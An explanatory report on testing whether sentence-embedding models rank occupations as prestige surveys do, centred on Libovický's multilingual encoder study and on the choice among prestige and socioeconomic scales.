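# Testing whether sentence embeddings rank jobs as prestige surveys do

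## Job prestige, sentence vectors and the question that joins them

Occupational prestige is the social standing that people attribute to a job, whoever holds it. Sociologists measure it by asking people in surveys to rate the standing of different jobs, then averaging the answers. A sentence encoder is a computer model that turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Search tools and other software use these vectors, called sentence embeddings, to measure how similar two texts are. Since encoders are trained on large amounts of human writing, their vectors may reflect how people regard different jobs. To test this, a researcher ranks a set of jobs once from the vectors and once from a survey, then checks how closely the two rankings agree.

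### What a prestige survey measures

The encyclopedia entry *Occupational Prestige* dates the modern surveys to 1947, when the National Opinion Research Center asked a national sample of Americans to evaluate occupations. The ratings below come from a 2012 successor in the US General Social Survey. Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015) describe the task in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*. An interviewer laid out a ladder of nine boxes, handed over cards that each named a job, and asked people to put every card in the box that matched "the social standing of the occupation". The instructions did not mention pay, schooling or usefulness, and the cards did not describe the people who do the jobs.

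Higher-paid jobs don't always have more prestige. *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) lists a mean rating of 6.1 for high school teachers and 4.3 for elevator repairers. The repairers are rated 1.8 points lower but earn about 65% more. Their median wage in May 2024 was $106,580, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Elevator and Escalator Installers and Repairers*, while the teachers' was $64,580, according to its *High School Teachers*. The comparison is loose because the ratings are twelve years older than the wages.

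Education does not fully explain prestige ratings either. Electricians and boilermakers (who build and repair boilers and vats) both typically start with a high school diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and boilermakers earn more. Yet raters gave electricians a 5.2 and boilermakers a 3.9.

Prestige also differs from usefulness. A fashion model rates 5.3 for prestige and a garbage collector 3.8, yet Slutskaya et al. (2025), who studied refuse collectors and street cleaners in and around London, count them among the low-status workers on whom society depends. In a British survey described in *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024), 1,219 people scored jobs from 0 to 100 for prestige and a different 1,210 scored them for social value. Cardiologist ranked first for prestige and ambulance paramedic ranked first for social value. *Occupational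 Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* (2024), which presents the survey's scores, calls the two "correlated but distinct".

These examples were chosen to show where prestige differs from pay and education, but overall the overlap is large. For 539 occupational categories, Hout and colleagues used the share of workers with at least some college education and the share earning $45,000 or more. Together, these two measures accounted for 70% of the variation in prestige, with nearly equal weight. A score that combines education and pay in this way is called a socioeconomic index. This overlap complicates tests of an encoder, because it could reach a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.70) with prestige by tracking only education and pay.

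### From a sentence to a vector

Older language models such as GloVe, from 2014, store one fixed vector for each word, so "attendant" has the same vector wherever it occurs. The usual way to represent "dentist's attendant" is to average the vectors for its words, which gives a vector somewhere between the two. Averaging also ignores word order, so "the dentist hired the attendant" and "the attendant hired the dentist" get the same vector. *Standard Occupation Classifier* (2025), a paper on sorting job advertisements into official categories, describes this failure to account for context as a weakness of word-by-word methods.

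A sentence encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each token a vector that depends on the tokens around it. It then combines these vectors into one, often by averaging them. The resulting vector has the same length for every sentence. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, for instance, produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, according to a comparison in the *EmbeddingGemma 2* report (2026).

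None of the 1,024 numbers has a label, and there is no reason to expect any single one to measure prestige. If the vectors reflect prestige, the jobs are more likely to be ordered along a direction that combines many of the numbers, and finding that direction takes a little geometry.

### Dot product, cosine and projection

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

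Suppose an encoder gave only two numbers per job, and that these (invented) vectors came out:

| Job | Vector | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) | Mean survey rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Electrician | (5, 0) | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Janitor | (4, −3) | 0.0 | 3.0 |

All three vectors have length 5. The dot product of dentist and electrician is 4×5 + 3×0 = 20, so their cosine similarity is 20/25 = 0.8. The similarity is also 0.8 for electrician and janitor, but only (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 for dentist and janitor. The cosines therefore place the electrician between the other two, but we can't tell from them whether the dentist or the janitor ranks higher.

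That requires a direction. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A job's projection onto this direction is the dot product of the job's vector and (0.6, 0.8). For the dentist, it is 0.6×4 + 0.8×3 = 4.8. The three projections are in the same order as the survey ratings. A direction proposed as running from low-prestige to high-prestige jobs is called a prestige axis, and a job's projection onto it is called its projection score.

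The ranking depends on the direction chosen. Projecting onto (1, 0) ranks the electrician first and ties the dentist with the janitor, and flipping (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, −0.8) reverses the ranking. The projection also depends on the vector's length. A job at (10, 0) would have a projection of 6.0 onto (0.6, 0.8), higher than the dentist's, although its cosine with that axis is 0.6 and the dentist's is 0.96. Many encoders scale every vector to length 1, and then projection and cosine agree.

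### How training makes similar sentences similar

Language models that learn by filling in hidden words produce good vectors for words in context. But they do not produce sentence vectors that can be compared directly, as Libovický (2023) notes in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, the study that comes closest to fully testing this report's question. Sentence-BERT, from 2019, addressed this problem by running the same network over two sentences and fine-tuning it on tasks about how the sentences relate, until sentences with similar meanings received similar vectors. Multilingual encoders are also meant to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors.

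Today the usual method is contrastive training. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) sets out the standard version. Each training example has a query q, a positive text p that belongs with it, and some negative texts n that do not. Write s(q, x) for the exponential of cos(q, x)/τ, where τ is a small number called the temperature. Training then pushes down the quantity

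loss = −log [ s(q, p) / ( s(q, p) + Σ s(q, n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the negatives. With one negative and τ = 0.1, an encoder that gives both texts a cosine of 0.5 with the query has a loss of about 0.69. If it moves the positive to 0.8 and the negative to 0.2, the loss drops to about 0.0025. The negatives are cheap to come by: *SEA-LION-Embedding* (2026) describes the typical practice as taking them from the same training batch, so that a text paired with one query serves as a negative for the others.

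Newer encoders differ from older ones mostly in the models they are built from. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compares 24 encoders, from LaBSE, one of the four Libovický tested, to recent ones built from large language models, such as Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Some recent encoders are also trained to imitate larger embedding models.

The training loss has no term for prestige, so any ordering of jobs by prestige must come indirectly, from the texts that training treats as belonging together or from what the underlying language model had already learned. The embeddings might not contain such an ordering, or the distances between them might not reveal it. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026), a study of eleven encoders, argues that modern encoders have a similar limitation with emotional content.

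### The question, stated exactly

Each job title is placed in the same sentence, and the encoder turns that sentence into a vector v. The question is whether there is a direction u for which the projection scores u·v rank the jobs as survey respondents do.

Finding a direction in the embeddings that ranks jobs as the survey does is far too easy. The 2012 survey covers 860 job titles, and an encoder may give each of them 1,024 numbers. When there are fewer jobs than numbers per job, there is almost always a direction that reproduces the survey's order perfectly, and another that reproduces alphabetical order. The useful question is therefore whether a direction agrees with ratings that were not used to choose it.

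Researchers can meet the condition in several ways. They can build the direction from descriptions of two opposite extremes, as *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) does for other properties of jobs. It embeds the occupations and projects them onto, for example, a line from non-computer work to computer-intensive work. Libovický instead used the first principal component, the direction along which the job vectors vary most. A third option is to fit the direction to the ratings of some jobs and test it on the rest.

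If sentence embeddings and prestige surveys agree well on how jobs rank, people tend to draw one of three conclusions, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The most modest claim is that the vectors contain the prestige ordering, meaning that someone who has ratings for some jobs can find a direction that ranks unseen jobs correctly. This can be true even if job vectors differ mainly by industry, with hospital jobs in one region and building trades in another, and only slightly by prestige within each industry.

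A stronger conclusion is that the prestige ordering is prominent, meaning that it accounts for much of the difference between job vectors and can be found without using any ratings. Evidence for this depends heavily on how the sentences are worded. Libovický found that the main direction separated high-prestige from low-prestige jobs with 85–93% accuracy, but the sentences all stated that working in the job "is considered prestigious". The result therefore does not show that prestige is prominent in the vectors of sentences that merely name a job.

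The third conclusion is that systems built on the vectors use the ordering, and this one can fail even when prestige is prominent. Take a search tool that ranks documents by the dot product of a query q with each document vector v. For any axis u of length 1, that product splits into two parts:

q·v = (q·u)(v·u) + the contribution of everything at right angles to u

The prestige axis adds nothing to the ranking if the query's projection onto it, q·u, is zero, however widely the documents spread along it. If q·u is 0.5, each extra unit of a document's projection adds half a point to its score. Showing that a system uses the axis therefore requires examining the system as it runs, for instance by removing the component along u from every vector and checking whether the results change.

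### Why people ask

One reason to run this test is to audit encoders, which are already used to process job titles. In *Ontology-Aligned Embeddings for Data-Driven Labour Market Analytics*, Hihn, Dittrich and colleagues (2025) trained a Sentence-BERT model to link any free-form German job title to the official classification of occupations. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that language models' assessments of particular occupations could carry over into recruitment and performance management systems. Libovický was also concerned about discrimination, and found that in one of the four encoders the job-prestige direction also tended to rank countries by wealth. A hiring tool built on such a model might mark applicants down because of the country they come from.

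The other motive is to measure cultural attitudes from text. Surveys are slow and expensive. The 2012 ratings required face-to-face interviews with 1,001 people, who each sorted up to 90 cards, and they cover one country in one year. Vectors cost almost nothing by comparison, and in principle they could extend the measurement to jobs, languages and periods that no survey has covered. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) draws on earlier research into what word vectors reveal about social class.

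Auditing a system and studying culture call for different evidence. An auditor needs to know whether the system uses the ordering, and a high correlation with a survey is at most a reason to check. Someone studying culture doesn't need to know that, but does need the ordering to reflect what people think of jobs and not just what the jobs pay. Libovický did not offer the method for studying culture, and warns that the study's correlations do not make it a reliable way to score job prestige, especially for drawing conclusions about occupational groups or individual people.

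## A complete test: four encoders, sixty jobs, thirteen languages

Libovický's study, published in the Findings volume of the 2023 EMNLP conference on language processing, mainly aimed to find what distinguishes European countries from one another in the vectors of multilingual encoders. Libovický used jobs as a comparison, to see whether a direction that orders jobs by prestige also orders countries. The job test is a small part of the paper, but it includes every step from survey to score, and the steps are simple to follow.

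### A method borrowed from moral judgements

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, devised the method to test whether some direction in an encoder's vectors runs from wrong actions to right ones. They chose 54 verbs, including "murder", "smile" and the fairly neutral "go", and put each into ten questions such as "Should I [verb]?" An English sentence encoder turned the 540 questions into vectors. The researchers averaged the ten vectors for each verb, so that the wording of any one question would have little effect, and computed the first principal component of the 54 averages. The moral score of any other phrase is its projection onto that component. They rescaled the scores so that "kill people", the most extreme phrase, scored −1.

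In a check of the scores, 29 people in a controlled study and 234 people online answered 117 yes-or-no questions. The balance of yes and no answers had a Pearson correlation with the scores of 0.78 in the small group and 0.79 in the large one. Pearson correlation compares the values themselves, not just their order. Most of the questions added something to a bare verb, as in "kill time", so most of the phrases had not been used to find the direction. Killing time got a harmless score of 0.4. Eating meat scored −0.6, although the online participants approved of it, with a balance of 0.8.

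The choice of verbs mattered a great deal. The team had picked verbs that an earlier method scored as good or bad, and added neutral ones. The first component accounted for about 26% of the variation among these verbs. With randomly chosen verbs the figure fell to about 15%, and the resulting scores correlated only moderately with people's answers or not at all. This is to be expected, because a principal component picks up whatever differs most among the items on the list. Morality is easy to find in a list full of verbs like "murder" and "smile", and prestige should be easy to find in a list of jobs from the two ends of a prestige survey.

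In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth, Libovický and colleagues (2022) had also already repeated the moral test in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German, using machine-translated verbs and questions. They first averaged the token vectors of XLM-R, a multilingual language model not trained as a sentence encoder. The resulting scores correlated weakly with people's answers (−0.30 to 0.10). A version trained as a sentence encoder reached correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 in the five languages.

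Hämmerl and colleagues also found that a single word could greatly change a score. In their multilingual encoder, the English sentence "Pure poison" scored −0.69, but its German translation, "Pures Gift", scored 0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English "gift". Job titles may be prone to the same kind of error because they are short and often get most of their meaning from one word.

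### Sixty jobs in seven sentences

Libovický replaced the verbs with jobs from the 2012 US survey, picking 30 high-prestige and 30 low-prestige jobs by hand and avoiding repetitions and jobs specific to the United States. The table sorts the jobs by field.

| List | Field | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| High | Health | dentist, pharmacist, psychiatrist, psychologist, surgeon |
| High | Education and scholarship | economist, high school teacher, school principal, university president, university professor |
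| High | Technology and design | architect, chemical engineer, computer scientist, network administrator, nuclear plant operator, software developer |
| High | Aviation | air traffic controller, airline pilot |
| High | Law, public office, finance and religion | army colonel, banker, fire department lieutenant, lawyer, mayor, policeman, priest |
| High | Arts and media | actor, author, fashion model, journalist, orchestra musician |
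| Low | Factory and workshop | assembly line worker, box-folding-machine operator, cattle killer, crushing-machine operator, pump operator, sewing machine operator, tire retreader, unskilled factory worker |
| Low | Cleaning | carwash attendant, dishwasher, dry cleaner, hotel chambermaid, janitor, shoeshiner, street sweeper |
| Low | Sales and counters | door-to-door salesman, hardware store salesperson, hotel desk clerk, railroad ticket agent, supermarket cashier, used car salesman |
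| Low | Food and drink | bartender, waiter |
| Low | Driving and delivery | bicycle messenger, leaflet distributor, taxicab driver |
| Low | Other | cable TV installer, ditch digger, stockroom attendant, telephone operator |

The electrician from the earlier example is on neither list, nor are most jobs of middling prestige. Most of the high-prestige jobs are professions and most of the low-prestige ones are manual or service work, so an axis running from manual to professional work would separate the two lists about as well as a prestige axis.

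Each job went into seven template sentences, such as "Being [JOB] is considered prestigious" and "People who work as [JOB] are looked upon with admiration". All seven attribute high standing to the job, whatever it is, so the encoders received sentences about the prestige of both dishwashers and surgeons.

Libovický put each of 60 jobs into seven English sentences, making 420. Machine translation systems then translated these into Bulgarian, Czech, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hungarian, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian and Spanish, for a total of 5,460 sentences including the English. Inserting the jobs before translating lets the translation system get the grammar right. German, for instance, has no article in "working as a surgeon". But any mistranslated job title becomes part of the test, and titles like "tire retreader" are easy to mistranslate.

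For each combination of encoder and language, Libovický averaged each job's seven vectors and took the first principal component of the 60 averages as the prestige axis. Four encoders and 13 languages give 52 axes. The survey ratings determined which jobs are on the list but were not used to compute the axes.

### The four encoders

Multilingual MPNet has 278 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained to copy another encoder. SBERT's *Multilingual Models* describes the procedure. A "teacher" encoder turns an English sentence into a vector, and training adjusts a multilingual "student" until its vectors for that sentence and its translation both nearly match the teacher's. Here the teacher was an English encoder, and the student started as XLM-R.

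Distilled mUSE is the smallest of the four encoders, with 135 million parameters. It too is a student model, distilled from the Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder. Both models were trained on several languages.

LaBSE is the largest, with 471 million parameters. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden words and, using sentences paired with their translations, to score the right translation clearly above other sentences.

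The fourth encoder, NLI-finetuned XLM-R, comes from Hämmerl and colleagues. They trained XLM-R on natural language inference, using pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first. The pairs were in the five languages of the moral test, but the training did not explicitly match sentences with their translations. Only three of those languages, Czech, English and German, are among Libovický's 13, so for the other ten the encoder relied on XLM-R's earlier training.

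### Separating the two lists

The test measured accuracy, the share of the 60 jobs that fell on the correct side of a cut-off along the axis. Average accuracy across the 13 languages was high for all four encoders.

| Encoder | Mean accuracy | Jobs on the wrong side, average per language |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MPNet | 0.93 | 4.0 |
| NLI-finetuned XLM-R | 0.91 | 5.7 |
| LaBSE | 0.88 | 7.4 |
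| Distilled mUSE | 0.85 | 9.2 |

Scores for individual languages varied more than these averages. NLI-finetuned XLM-R got 59 of the 60 jobs right in Spanish, which was not in its inference training, and 50 in French. Distilled mUSE got 54 right in Czech but only 47 in Finnish.

Computing an accuracy from a principal component requires two further choices. The first is the sign, because the calculation does not determine which end of the component is the prestigious one. The second is the cut-off, which could be the average score, the median, or whichever value best separates the lists. Libovický does not state either choice in the paper, though the code is public on GitHub.

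If jobs had random scores, splitting them at the median and picking the better sign would give an average accuracy of about 55%. Picking the best cut-off as well would raise it to about 60%, so even these choices could not produce 85–93% from noise. They could account for some of the differences between encoders, however, and I would not read much into the gap between 0.88 and 0.91.

The accuracies also correspond exactly to whole numbers of jobs out of 60, which implies that Libovický scored each axis on the same jobs that produced it. This matters less than it would for a direction fitted to the ratings, because the component was computed without them. But it means the study did not test the axes on new jobs, whereas Schramowski and colleagues scored dozens of phrases they had not used to find their direction. They also compared their scores with graded human answers. Accuracy is a coarser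 measure, since it counts a surgeon and a fashion model as equally correct if both land on the high side, however far along it each one falls.

### Agreement between languages

If the axis reflects something stable about jobs, a job should have a similar position on it in every language. Libovický checked this by correlating the job scores for each pair of languages. The correlations were relatively low for multilingual MPNet and distilled mUSE, and higher for the other two encoders.

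Multilingual MPNet therefore had the best accuracy and some of the weakest agreement between languages. These results are compatible because a job can move a long way along the axis from one language to another without crossing the cut-off. High accuracy alone guarantees a fair amount of agreement. If two languages both placed all 30 high-prestige jobs above all 30 low-prestige ones, but ordered the jobs within each group at random, their rank correlation would still average 0.75. Relatively low correlations suggest that the finer ordering is unreliable, and that ordering is most of what a prestige survey provides.

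Libovický then looked at what predicts agreement between languages. For three of the encoders, the best predictor was shared vocabulary, which correlated with agreement at 0.46 for multilingual MPNet, 0.44 for LaBSE and 0.32 for distilled mUSE. Differences in national wealth correlated with it less strongly, at 0.19 or below. This suggests that the scores depend partly on the words for the jobs, and it is some evidence against treating differences between languages as differences in national attitudes. The exception was NLI-finetuned XLM-R, whose scores differed little between languages. Geographical distance predicted those differences better (0.39) than shared vocabulary did (0.06).

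These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier moral test. Hämmerl and colleagues found that an encoder trained on translated sentence pairs gave almost the same moral scores in every language. Scores from different languages agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people's judgments, and they concluded that such training more or less erases cultural differences. Yet multilingual MPNet, which was also trained on translated pairs, showed relatively low agreement between languages on jobs, while NLI-finetuned XLM-R, which was not trained on them, showed higher agreement. Bad translations alone can't explain the contrast between Libovický's encoders, since all four received the same translations.

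### The job axis applied to countries

For the country comparison, Libovický wrote thirteen more templates that only state where people come from and seven that attribute prestige to being from a country. The paper reports 40 countries, but its appendix lists 42. Libovický computed the first principal component from each set and correlated it with the countries' 2019 GDP per person. Libovický also projected the country-prestige sentences onto the axis from the job sentences.

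| Encoder | GDP correlation, plain country sentences | GDP correlation, country-prestige sentences | GDP correlation, job axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MPNet | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Distilled mUSE | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| LaBSE | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| NLI-finetuned XLM-R | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The first two columns are nearly identical. These encoders order European countries by wealth whether or not the sentence mentions prestige. There is no equivalent comparison for jobs, and we can't infer what it would show from the result for countries.

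Distilled mUSE stands out in the last column. Its job axis also matched the division between Eastern and Western Europe in nine of the 13 languages, compared with three for LaBSE and one for each of the others. Libovický concludes that distilled mUSE connects job prestige with country of origin and that the other three encoders do not.

The results for individual languages complicate both halves of that conclusion. For NLI-finetuned XLM-R, Libovický gives a GDP correlation in only two languages, Bulgarian (0.57) and Italian (0.41). The other eleven cells are blank, and the average comes to 0.08 only if each blank counts as zero. Distilled mUSE has three blanks, and its other ten correlations average 0.53, with a minimum of 0.32. With about 40 countries, a correlation must reach roughly 0.31 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the blanks are probably correlations that fell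 short of it. If so, the averages near 0.08 could leave out a number of modest correlations, and "little relation to GDP" is a safer summary than "none".

The published correlations also seem to be reported without their signs. On distilled mUSE's job axis, the German-speaking countries lie towards the negative end in Bulgarian and the former Yugoslav countries towards the positive end. In English, the former Yugoslav countries are at the negative end and the older EU members at the positive end. Yet the GDP correlation is positive in both languages, at 0.63 and 0.62. The figures therefore show how closely the job axis follows wealth, but not whether richer countries fall at the same end as surgeons or dishwashers. A system that used the axis could treat applicants differently by nationality in either case, but which nationalities it would disadvantage depends on the sign.

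Libovický links the exception to distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a larger one, and cites earlier findings that distilled models show more bias. That may be right, but multilingual MPNet is also distilled, and its job axis has little relation to GDP. Distilled mUSE differs from it in size, in the model it copies and in the language model it started from, and one encoder is too few to tell which of these differences matters.

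### Limits and later work

The test applies ratings from an American survey to 12 languages besides English. Libovický assumes that European countries are culturally close enough to the United States for the ratings to apply, and that they are all about equally close, but does not guarantee that the method works outside the Western world. The assumption is fairly mild when the jobs are split into only two broad groups, since few Europeans would rank a dishwasher above a surgeon. It would matter more in a test of the full ranking. If Romanians respected priests more than Americans do, an encoder that correctly captured this in Romanian would score lower for it.

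The results also support Libovický's warning against using the axis to score jobs. Even after most of the difficult cases were removed, the axis misplaced four to nine of the 60 jobs, so it cannot replace a survey.

Apparently no one has published a repeat of the test on encoders from 2025 or 2026. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* is the closest later work. It uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to embed neutral descriptions of what each occupation involves, with a line from non-computer to computer-intensive work. That line concerns the content of a job rather than its prestige, so the results don't directly bear on prestige.

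Older encoders are still used for job titles. In *Multilingual Job Title Matching with MPNet-Based Sentence Transformers*, Brikman, Sana and Ruegger fine-tuned a multilingual MPNet for a 2025 competition in matching job titles across languages. The model has 278 million parameters, the same size as the one Libovický tested, and their version came 32nd on the public leaderboard. Researchers could easily run Libovický's test on newer encoders, since it requires only 5,460 short sentences, or 420 for English alone.

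## Choosing the survey scale

Libovický used the 2012 US ratings only to divide jobs into a high list and a low list. A test of the full ranking depends much more on the choice of scale, because scales disagree most about the jobs in the middle. Some scales average people's opinions, while others combine workers' education and pay. One international scale still uses surveys from the 1950s to the 1970s.

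### Collecting the 2012 ratings

The General Social Survey (GSS) divided its 860 job titles among respondents because rating them all in one sitting would be too tiring. Each person rated the same 20 core titles, including lawyer, barber and janitor, plus one of twelve batches of 70 titles. Respondents could skip any job they couldn't place on the nine-step ladder, and could move cards at the end.

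With 1,001 raters, a core title could get up to 1,001 ratings and a batch title about 83. The batches had between 74 and 96 raters, according to Smith and Son, and unfamiliar jobs got fewer ratings. Nearly a quarter of the people given a card for "skycap", an airport porter, did not rate it, leaving only 58 ratings.

People sometimes rate jobs they have never heard of. Nakao and Treas's *Computing 1989 Occupational Prestige Scores* describes the 1989 round of the survey, which included two made-up job titles, "fooser" and "persologist". About half the people who saw these titles rated them, with only the words to go on. For obscure jobs, then, an encoder may agree with the survey just because the title sounds grand or humble.

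A full set of answers in 2012 would have come to 90,090 ratings. The actual number was 86,970, and Hout and colleagues then removed four groups of raters:

| Reason for removal | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings apparently recorded upside down | 11 | 986 |
| Fewer than 20 jobs rated | 11 | 147 |
| Every job on the same step | 8 | 719 |
| Very little variation (standard deviation below 0.9 steps) | 25 | 2,238 |

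That left 946 raters and, according to Hout and colleagues, 82,800 ratings. Subtracting the numbers in the table gives 82,880, so one of the published figures is probably wrong, but the difference is too small to matter.

Some of the people removed may have meant their answers. Smith and Son speculate that those who put every job on step five were rejecting the idea of a hierarchy. They also found no definitive proof that the 11 upside-down sets of ratings were mistakes. The final scores therefore describe people who were willing to rank jobs and did so in roughly the usual direction. Removing the others probably has little effect on the order of the jobs. In 1989, 41 people gave ratings that correlated negatively with the average, and Nakao and Treas found that scores with and without them correlated at 0.999.

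### From ratings to scores

The standard prestige score puts the mean rating on a scale from 0 to 100:

standard score = 12.5 × (mean rating − 1)

Electricians have a mean rating of 5.2, so their score is 12.5 × (5.2 − 1) = 52.5. Surgeons' rating of 7.7 becomes 83.75, and street corner drug dealers' 1.9 becomes 11.25. The formula does not change the order of the jobs, so a rank correlation is the same whether it uses the ratings or the scores.

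The threshold prestige score is the percentage of raters who put the job on step five or higher. Calculating it requires the number of people who chose each step, which Smith and Son do not list. Suppose that 80 people rated electricians as follows (these numbers are invented to match the real mean):

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 24 | 17 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

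The 80 ratings add up to 415, so the mean is 5.19 and the standard score is 52.3. Fifty-six of the 80 people chose step five or higher, so the threshold score is 70.

The two scores respond differently when people change their ratings. If ten people moved electricians from step five to step four, the threshold score would fall from 70 to 57.5, but the standard score would fall by only 1.6 points. If they moved electricians from step five to step nine instead, the standard score would rise by 6.25 points and the threshold score would stay at 70.

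Both scores have a possible weakness, which is that different people rated different jobs. Electricians were in batch six and elevator repairers in batch seven. If batch six happened to contain more generous raters, electricians would gain an advantage that had nothing to do with their standing. Hout and colleagues correct for this with the model

y = μ + α + β + ε

where y is one person's rating of one job, μ is the overall average, α is the difference due to the job, β is the difference due to the rater, and ε is whatever remains. The model estimates β from all the jobs that a person rated, and the 20 core titles make raters from different batches comparable. Say that one person tends to rate jobs a full step (12.5 points) above the average and puts electricians on step six, which is worth 62.5 points. Roughly speaking, the model attributes 12.5 of those points to the rater's generosity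 and counts the answer as 50. For threshold scores, where each answer is either above or below the line, Hout and colleagues use a logistic version of the model.

The correction makes little difference overall. Adjusted and unadjusted threshold scores correlate at 0.996, though a few jobs move by as much as 10 percentage points. Raters differ in generosity, but random assignment spreads the generous ones fairly evenly across batches. In 1989, Nakao and Treas made no correction. They compared the averages from ten groups of raters on 40 shared titles and found correlations of about 0.99 or higher between every pair of groups.

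### Crowding in the middle

Standard scores cluster near the mean. Hout and colleagues found that 25% of occupations lie within five points of it and 48% within ten. Ten points is less than one step on the ladder, so a test on all the jobs compares many pairs that the public barely distinguishes.

One pair of titles shows how uncertain these small differences are. Raters gave "funeral director" a 4.9 and "funeral home director" a 5.5, although the titles describe much the same job. The two titles were in different batches, and their standard scores are 7.5 points apart. The gap may come partly from the wording and partly from chance. Survey error of this kind also limits how high a correlation any model can reach.

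Threshold scores spread out much more evenly, which is why Hout and colleagues recommend them. This helps in regressions, but the advantage largely disappears in a rank correlation, which ignores the distances between scores. There, spreading out crowded scores helps only if it also puts the jobs in a better order. Threshold scores also discard information at the extremes. Once nearly everyone puts two jobs on step five or higher, the scores can hardly separate them, even if one job is usually on step six and the other on step eight.

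The standard score is the better default for ranking individual titles, and the threshold score is a useful check. Another reason to prefer the standard score is that every title's mean rating is easy to find, while Hout and colleagues' published threshold scores cover 539 census categories. Most of these categories rest on a single title, but some combine very different jobs. "Managers, all other" includes the manager of a supermarket (4.9) and the manager of an escort service (3.3), and "physicians and surgeons" includes both surgeons (7.7) and psychiatrists (6.6).

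The published means are rounded to one decimal place. They range from 1.9 to 7.7, which allows only 59 possible values for 860 titles, so many jobs tie. If the individual ratings are available, it is better to recalculate the means from them.

### Whose opinion the average reflects

The average ranking is much more stable than the individual ratings behind it. In 1989 a typical person's ratings correlated with the overall average at only 0.61, even though averages from different groups of raters agreed almost perfectly. An encoder that correlated with the survey at 0.8 would be closer to the average than most participants were. Averaging removes individual quirks, and an encoder is trained on text by many people, so the higher correlation would not mean that it understands prestige better than they do.

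Some groups also agree more than others. Lynn, Shi and Kiley (2024), in *Intersectional Group Agreement on the Occupational Order*, divided the 1989 and 2012 raters by race, sex and education, and measured how far any two people differed on the core titles. On their index, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than random answers would give. The groups ranged from about 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 means an average gap of about one and a half steps per job. Highly educated White men and women agreed most, both within each sex and between the sexes. Less advantaged groups agreed less and did not share an alternative ranking.

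If the other groups' disagreements mostly cancel out, the average will lean towards the view of educated White raters, even though they are a minority. Lynn and colleagues draw one explanation from earlier research, that educated people apply a simple rule: good jobs require higher education and bad jobs do not. If so, an axis based on schooling would match their answers particularly well.

However, the index probably exaggerates disagreement about order, because it counts a generous rater and a strict one as disagreeing even if they rank the jobs identically. Some of the groups were also small, so the exact differences between them are uncertain.

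### Scales built from education and pay

A socioeconomic index replaces the ratings with predictions. The encyclopedia entry *Occupational Prestige* traces the method to Otis Dudley Duncan, who in 1961 used education and income figures from the 1950 census to give every occupation a predicted prestige score. The predictions were useful because the prestige survey of the time covered only some of the occupations in the census.

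Hout and colleagues built the 2012 version from the adjusted threshold scores. In its simplest form, the equation is

predicted prestige = 3.0 + 0.433 × E + 0.440 × P

where E is the percentage of workers with at least some college education and P is the percentage earning $45,000 or more. If E is 60 and P is 50, the prediction is about 51. Their preferred version transforms the percentages first, but uses the same two ingredients. Adding the share of women or of Black workers did not significantly improve it.

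Occupations with the same E and P get the same score, whatever people think of them. The index also depends on decisions about how to measure pay. Hout and colleagues first planned to use hourly wages, but only 75% of physicians and surgeons passed the wage threshold, compared with 92% of nurse practitioners, because the doctors worked such long hours. They switched to annual earnings to avoid such results. That was sensible, but it means expectations about the right ranking helped shape the index.

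Researchers who compare countries usually use other scales. The Standard International Occupational Prestige Scale (SIOPS), which Donald Treiman published in 1977, combines prestige surveys from many countries. The International Socio-Economic Index (ISEI), from 1992, is the most widely used occupational scale in European social science. It is based on the education and earnings of people in each occupation and, unlike Duncan's index, does not use prestige ratings to set the weights. The CAMSIS scale orders occupations by who marries whom. Oesch, Lipps and colleagues (2025) propose a new scale based on earnings.

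These scales tend to correlate, but matching one does not mean the same thing as matching another.

| Scale | Basis | What a close match would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| GSS ratings | Opinions of Americans in 2012 | The axis orders jobs much as Americans did |
| US socioeconomic index | Education and pay, weighted to predict the GSS ratings | The axis may follow education and pay |
| SIOPS | Older prestige surveys from many countries | The axis follows a broad order common to many countries |
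| ISEI | Education and earnings, without prestige ratings | The axis follows socioeconomic position |
| CAMSIS | Marriages between people in different occupations | The axis reflects which workers mix socially |

Because of the overlap, a high correlation with the ISEI or the US index is weak evidence about prestige. Comparing an encoder's correlations with the index and with the ratings, on the same jobs, is more informative. If the encoder matches the index better than it matches the ratings, education and pay are the simplest explanation. A better match with the ratings would suggest that the encoder also captures something else people respect, provided the gap is larger than sampling error could produce.

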